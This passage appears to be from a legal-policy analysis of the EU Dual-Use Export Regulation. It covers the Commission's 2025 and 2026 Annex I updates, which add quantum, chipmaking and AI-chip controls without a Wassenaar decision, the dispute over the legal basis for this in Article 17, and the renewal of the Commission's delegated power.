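The Regulation provides for an evaluation between 2026 and 2028. The Commission wanted to bring it forward to the first quarter of 2025, with a supporting study in 2024, after which it might propose changes. The Council only took note of this plan. Ministers argued that some parts of the 2021 Regulation were not yet in use or were still being tested, and asked for a say in the terms of the study. According to the Dutch government, a considerable number of Member States had reservations even about a partial early evaluation.

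The Commission announced the start of the overall evaluation on 25 June 2026, in *Report highlights EU’s continued efforts to improve effective control of exports* (2026), more than a year after the early date it had proposed. The public consultation ran from 23 July to 15 October, with separate surveys for businesses and researchers. By then the Commission had begun to add items without a regime decision, so the evaluation could no longer inform that choice.

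The European Commission's *Open Public Consultation and Call for Evidence* covers the cyber-surveillance control in Article 5 and the Regulation's effect on security, human rights, transparency, legitimate trade and the burden on companies. The evaluation will also examine whether exporters compete on equal terms within the single market and whether the rules have helped innovation and international research, according to Finland's Ministry for Foreign Affairs' *EU opens targeted consultation to evaluate Dual-Use Regulation*. The Commission said changes may be necessary to address new security threats while reducing paperwork, as summarised in MLex's *European Commission seeks feedback on dual-use export controls* (2026). Those aims can conflict because every new entry in Annex I creates more licensing work.

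Licensing is the main concern of the European Quantum Industry Consortium (QuIC), an association of quantum companies. Ivezic (*Quantum Export Controls*, 2026) reports that QuIC wants faster decisions and the addition of South Korea to EU001, the general authorisation for close partners. Individual authorisations for South Korea were worth EUR 2.6 billion across all dual-use items in 2024, about a tenth of the total, so the change could remove many sales from case-by-case review. Ivezic notes that QuIC provides no data on how long licences take, which makes it hard to judge how serious the delays are.

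The Commission must report its findings to Parliament, the Council and the European Economic and Social Committee. If it then seeks the broader power it raised in 2024, Parliament and a qualified majority of governments will have to agree to amend the Regulation. In May 2024 the Dutch government saw no support among the Member States for reopening the text.

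## The 2025 and 2026 list updates: controls without a Wassenaar decision

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/2547* (2024) updated Annex I by copying changes that the multilateral regimes had formally adopted in 2023. It was the last update to follow this method. A year later the Commission added controls that the Wassenaar Arrangement had not adopted, covering quantum computers, chipmaking machines and AI chips. It again used a delegated act, but based the update partly on commitments that the Member States had made among themselves.

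### From a commitment in May to a control in November

According to the preamble to *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2003* (2025), the Member States told the European Commission on 23 May 2025 that they had all accepted further commitments to control additional items, "also as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement". The preamble does not reproduce the commitments or name the items.

The Commission sent the documents to Parliament and Council on 5 June, consulted national experts on 12 June and adopted the act on 8 September. Neither institution objected. The new list appeared in the Official Journal on 14 November and took effect the next day, just under six months after the governments made their commitments.

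In a memorandum attached to the unnumbered version, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 8.9.2025 amending Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025), the Commission explained that the regimes had changed little in 2024 because of "the behaviour of Russia" since the invasion of Ukraine. It still did not say which proposals had failed.

Parliament and Council had little room to object to particular items. The act replaces the whole of Annex I, so neither institution could have blocked the new quantum controls without also rejecting the routine updates from the regimes.

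The new items are easy to find because the last three digits of a code show where the entry comes from. Wassenaar entries start at 001, missile entries at 101, nuclear entries at 201 and Australia Group entries at 301. The 2025 act introduced a series starting at 501, which Pillsbury's *New EU and UK Export Controls on Emerging Technologies* describes as "EU-only" controls. That name is slightly misleading, since Pillsbury also expected the United Kingdom to adopt its own controls.

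The *Summary of 2025 amendments to Annex I to Regulation (EU) 2021/821* lists 16 headings in the new series, 11 of them in electronics. Peptide synthesisers, which the University of Liège's *Publication of the updated Annex I to Regulation 2021/821 for 2025* includes among the main changes, are outside that series and have an Australia Group number instead.

### Does Article 17 allow it?

Article 17(1) empowers the Commission to amend Annex I "in conformity with the relevant obligations and commitments" that Member States "have accepted as members of the international non-proliferation regimes and export control arrangements". Until 2025, such commitments followed from decisions of the relevant regime. The legal basis for the new items depends on whether governments can also accept a commitment without such a decision.

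The European Commission answered with only one sentence in its memorandum. It wrote that the power covers certain commitments that states have made as Wassenaar members but that "have not yet been added to the control list".

The wording gives this reading some support, because Article 17 refers to what Member States have accepted and does not explicitly require the regime to have adopted it. Wassenaar decisions are not legally binding either, so a promise by 26 members to control quantum computers is similar in kind to the promise they make after a successful plenary.

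This reading makes it unclear what "as members" adds. If the words only describe who is making the promise, the EU governments could promise to control almost anything and the Commission could list it. Parliament would lose its role as co-legislator over new controls and could only reject a list as a whole. Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, the basis for delegated acts, requires the law to define the scope of a delegated power, and a limit that governments can move by declaration hardly does that. The Dutch government warned in 2024 that using Article 17 this way would break with the existing interpretation.

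The Commission could reply that the items had gone through technical discussion in the Wassenaar Arrangement and failed only because of a veto. That would make the new method a much narrower power, limited to blocked proposals. This argument makes the Commission's reading defensible, but the act does not contain the condition, and the talks are confidential, so outsiders cannot check whether each item meets it.

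The period in which governments and EU institutions could ask the Court of Justice to annul the act ended in early 2026, a little over two months after publication. An exporter whose export licence application fails could still argue before a national court that the listing is invalid, and that court could refer the question to the Court of Justice. No court appears to have ruled on this point.

A smaller problem is that Cyprus almost certainly could not have accepted the May 2025 commitments as a member of the Wassenaar Arrangement. It was outside the Arrangement in 2024, and the Arrangement still has 42 members. The word "also" in the preamble probably covers this, with 26 states accepting the commitments as members and Cyprus accepting them only as an EU state.

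This is unlikely to make the act unlawful. Annex I has long included controls from the Missile Technology Control Regime, to which several Member States do not belong. But the same reasoning suggests Article 17 does not require unanimity, because it refers to "Member States" without saying "all". The Commission has not tried to rely on a commitment from a smaller group of Member States. The Dutch government's view that a common system needs the support of every Member State suggests such an attempt would meet resistance.

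### The new quantum and chipmaking entries

Most of the important additions had already appeared on national lists.

| Entry in Annex I | What it covers | Earlier national controls |
|---|---|---|
| 3B501.f | Lithography machines | Netherlands |
| 3B501.m | Protective films for EUV lithography | Netherlands |
| 3B501.n | Equipment for depositing thin layers on chips | Netherlands |
| 3B501.k | Dry-etching machines | Spain, Germany |
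| 3B503 | Scanning electron microscopes | Spain, Germany |
| 3D507 | Software that extracts a chip's layout | Spain |
| 3E505 | Technology for transistors with a gate on all sides | Spain |
| 4A506 | Quantum computers | Spain, Germany, France |

Germany had introduced its controls in 2024 through the *Einundzwanzigste Verordnung zur Änderung der Außenwirtschaftsverordnung* (Bundesregierung, 2024). In it, the federal government said it wanted to promote emerging technologies while preventing their uncontrolled spread for military purposes.

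The quantum entries also cover supporting equipment for quantum computers. Many quantum processors work only at temperatures close to absolute zero, so entry 3A504 covers cooling systems that can remove at least 600 microwatts of heat at 0.1 kelvin or below for more than 48 hours. Other entries cover chips designed to run at 4.5 kelvin or below and amplifiers that boost very faint microwave signals while adding almost no noise. A country that cannot buy a complete quantum computer may want these parts to build one, but several are also used in ordinary physics laboratories.

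The lithography entry repeats the main limits of the Dutch list. Annex I already had a Wassenaar entry for machines that can print features of 45 nanometres or less, but the two entries calculate feature size differently. The older entry uses a factor of 0.35, while the new one uses the Dutch factor of 0.25, which is the physical limit for a single exposure. For a machine with 193-nanometre light and an aperture of 1.35, the older formula gives 50 nanometres and the new one gives 36. Such a machine therefore fell outside the Wassenaar entry, but it now needs an authorisation if its alignment is precise enough.

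Putting these items in Annex I closes the loophole the Commission had described for Spanish products. A customer in another Member State who buys a listed quantum computer from Spain now needs an authorisation to export it from the EU.

The change also makes some sales easier, because exporters can normally use general authorisation EU001 once an item is listed in Annex I. A Spanish company selling a listed quantum computer to an American laboratory should no longer need an individual authorisation, which removes its disadvantage against a German competitor.

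### Calculating whether an AI chip needs an authorisation

Entry 3A501.a.16 covers chips with a "total processing performance", or TPP, of 6,000 or more. The formula is:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is how many trillion multiply-and-add steps the chip can perform each second. The factor of 2 follows the industry convention of counting each step as two operations. The bit length is the size of the numbers that the chip multiplies. If a chip can work at several bit lengths, the highest result counts.

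Nvidia advertises the most powerful version of its H100, a chip widely used to train AI models, at 1,979 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers. This figure assumes "sparse" data, in which the chip can skip many zeros. Under the entry, only performance on "dense" data counts, which is half as high, at about 989 trillion. Nvidia already counts each step as two operations, so the exporter only has to multiply by 16. The result is about 15,800, so the H100 needs an authorisation. Nvidia's older A100 reaches 312 trillion dense operations per second at 16 bits, which gives 4,992, so this entry does not cover it.

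The official example in the act, as published in November 2025, is wrong for the A100. It gives 300 trillion operations at 16 bits as enough to reach the threshold of 6,000, but 300 times 16 is 4,800. The correct figure is 375 trillion. The United States uses 4,800 as a threshold in its chip controls, so the drafters probably adapted an American text and corrected only the 8-bit half of the example. An exporter who relied on the example instead of the formula could apply for an authorisation that this entry does not require.

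Entry 4A507 extends the control to computers and electronic assemblies that contain a listed chip, so a server with one H100 also needs an authorisation. Annex I covers used goods as well as new ones. These chips come mainly from American companies, so the EU control matters most when someone in Europe resells them. American rules often apply to those resales too.

The chips that remain on Finland's national list are presumably less powerful ones, since a national list can cover only items outside Annex I.

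### The 2026 update

The Commission used the method again in the update it announced on 14 September 2026. The Brussels Times reported that this update was based partly on further commitments by Member States. According to AEB, a supplier of customs software, the update is Delegated Regulation 2026/2288, published on 19 November.

The largest group of additions again concerns chipmaking. It includes equipment for depositing molybdenum and ruthenium, machines that clean wafers one at a time, and equipment for developing and inspecting the EUV masks that carry a chip's pattern. The Commission also widened the entry on integrated circuits and added power switches and rotary encoders, which measure the angle of a turning part. Equipment for 3D printing with energetic materials, which Spain had controlled since 2023, is now on the common list.

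AEB places the chipmaking equipment under 3B501 and the electronic components under 3A501, both in the new EU series. The Wassenaar plenary chair named no new controls in the statement on 2025, so most of these additions are probably based on the Member States' own commitments. Some other additions have a less clear origin, including technology for axial compressors in gas turbine engines and certain software libraries for information security.

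Governments discussed the 2026 additions in the Council's Working Party on Dual Use Goods, during Cyprus's Council presidency. The Austrian Parliament's *2026 Update of the EU Dual Use Control List* (2026), a register of documents sent from Brussels, lists a first paper for the 27 January meeting and a revised one for 21 April. The revised paper is marked for restricted circulation, so exporters could not follow how governments chose the items.

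The same register contains a sign that national lists will continue. In January 2026 the Flemish government, which handles export licences in its part of Belgium, gave the other Member States a translation of a control that it intended to adopt under Article 9 after 5 February. The 2025 Recommendation calls for such advance notice. Because the common list changes once a year, a government that sees a more urgent risk still has reason to act alone.

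### The renewal of the Commission's power

Article 18 gave the Commission the power to amend Annex I for five years, from 9 September 2021 to September 2026. The power extends automatically for another five years unless Parliament or the Council objects at least three months before the period ends. To inform their decision, the Commission had to report on its use of the power at least nine months before the end of the period, by 9 December 2025.

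The report, dated 24 July 2026, was more than seven months late and came about six weeks after the deadline for objections. Parliament and Council therefore let the power continue without the report meant to help them decide. The delay probably does not affect the extension, which depends on the absence of an objection. Either institution can still revoke the power at any time.

In the report, the European Commission counts seven delegated acts up to December 2025, of which six updated the list and one removed Russia from the EU general authorisations. The Commission mentions the use of commitments that the Wassenaar Arrangement had not adopted in part of one sentence and does not discuss whether Article 17 allows this. It concluded that there was "a clear need" for a tacit extension.

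The Commission announced the 2026 update days after the first five-year period of its power to update the list ended. The power now runs until September 2031. If Parliament wants to limit the new method before then, it can object to a particular update, revoke the power, or seek a change to Article 17 through the ordinary legislative procedure. Revocation is unlikely because it would also stop the routine updates from the regimes.

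### Arguments over the common list

Lawyers have described the 2025 update differently. Helder's *EU updates dual use export control list* (2025) presented it as reflecting recent "decisions and commitments" under the four regimes, which makes it sound much like a normal annual revision. Hogan Lovells' *EU updates dual-use control list* called it a "shift in export control policy". The second description is more accurate for the new series, since the EU had not previously used a delegated act to list items that a regime had failed to adopt.

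CMS's *EU's common dual-use export control list set for update* goes further and presents the update as a step towards using export controls as a "broader economic security toolkit". On this view, the EU now treats quantum technology, chips, advanced materials and biotechnology as strategic sectors. If economic security is the aim, it is hard to reconcile with the legal basis, because the Wassenaar Arrangement exists to prevent destabilising build-ups of arms and related technology, while economic security can also include keeping a commercial lead. The entries can serve either purpose, and national authorities must still judge each application by the criteria in the Regulation.

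Supporters expected a common list to protect individual governments. Holland High Tech, a Dutch technology industry organisation, wrote that centralising decisions was meant to prevent Member States from facing pressure alone, as the Netherlands had over ASML. That protection proved limited in 2026, during the American campaign for the MATCH Act. Lithography machines had been on the common list for months, but Washington still targeted ASML because the Dutch authorities decide which of its machines can go to China. The Netherlands, however, received more open support from other governments than it might have had for a purely national control.

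Holland High Tech also reported warnings that the EU should be careful with China, which restricts exports of critical minerals. In July 2026, China banned exports of dual-use items to 14 EU entities, including the German arms manufacturer Rheinmetall. Xinhua's *China adds 14 EU entities to export control list* (2026) quotes the commerce ministry as saying that the ban was a response to EU sanctions on 14 companies from mainland China and Hong Kong. This shows that China is willing to respond in kind when the EU sanctions specific Chinese companies, but it is weak evidence of how China would respond to Annex I controls, which do not single out any country.

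The Dutch government had also warned of a precedent that other members of the Wassenaar Arrangement would notice. So far the Arrangement has continued to update its lists. The Council had asked in 2024 about adding items "temporarily", but the 2025 act has no expiry date and no provision for removing an item if the Arrangement later rejects or changes the control. The Commission's words "not yet" imply that it expects the Arrangement to adopt the controls later, but Russia can prevent this while it remains a member.

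Companies often care most about how long an authorisation takes. A common entry does not shorten the procedure in any Member State, so it does not meet the quantum consortium QuIC's request for faster decisions. It also does not determine who may buy the product, because national authorities still decide each application.

The method also requires all 27 governments to agree on each update. Hungary accepted the 2025 commitments, although the Dutch party D66 had feared it might block additions. In future, any government could keep a proposed control off the common list by objecting, and the others would have to use their national lists again.
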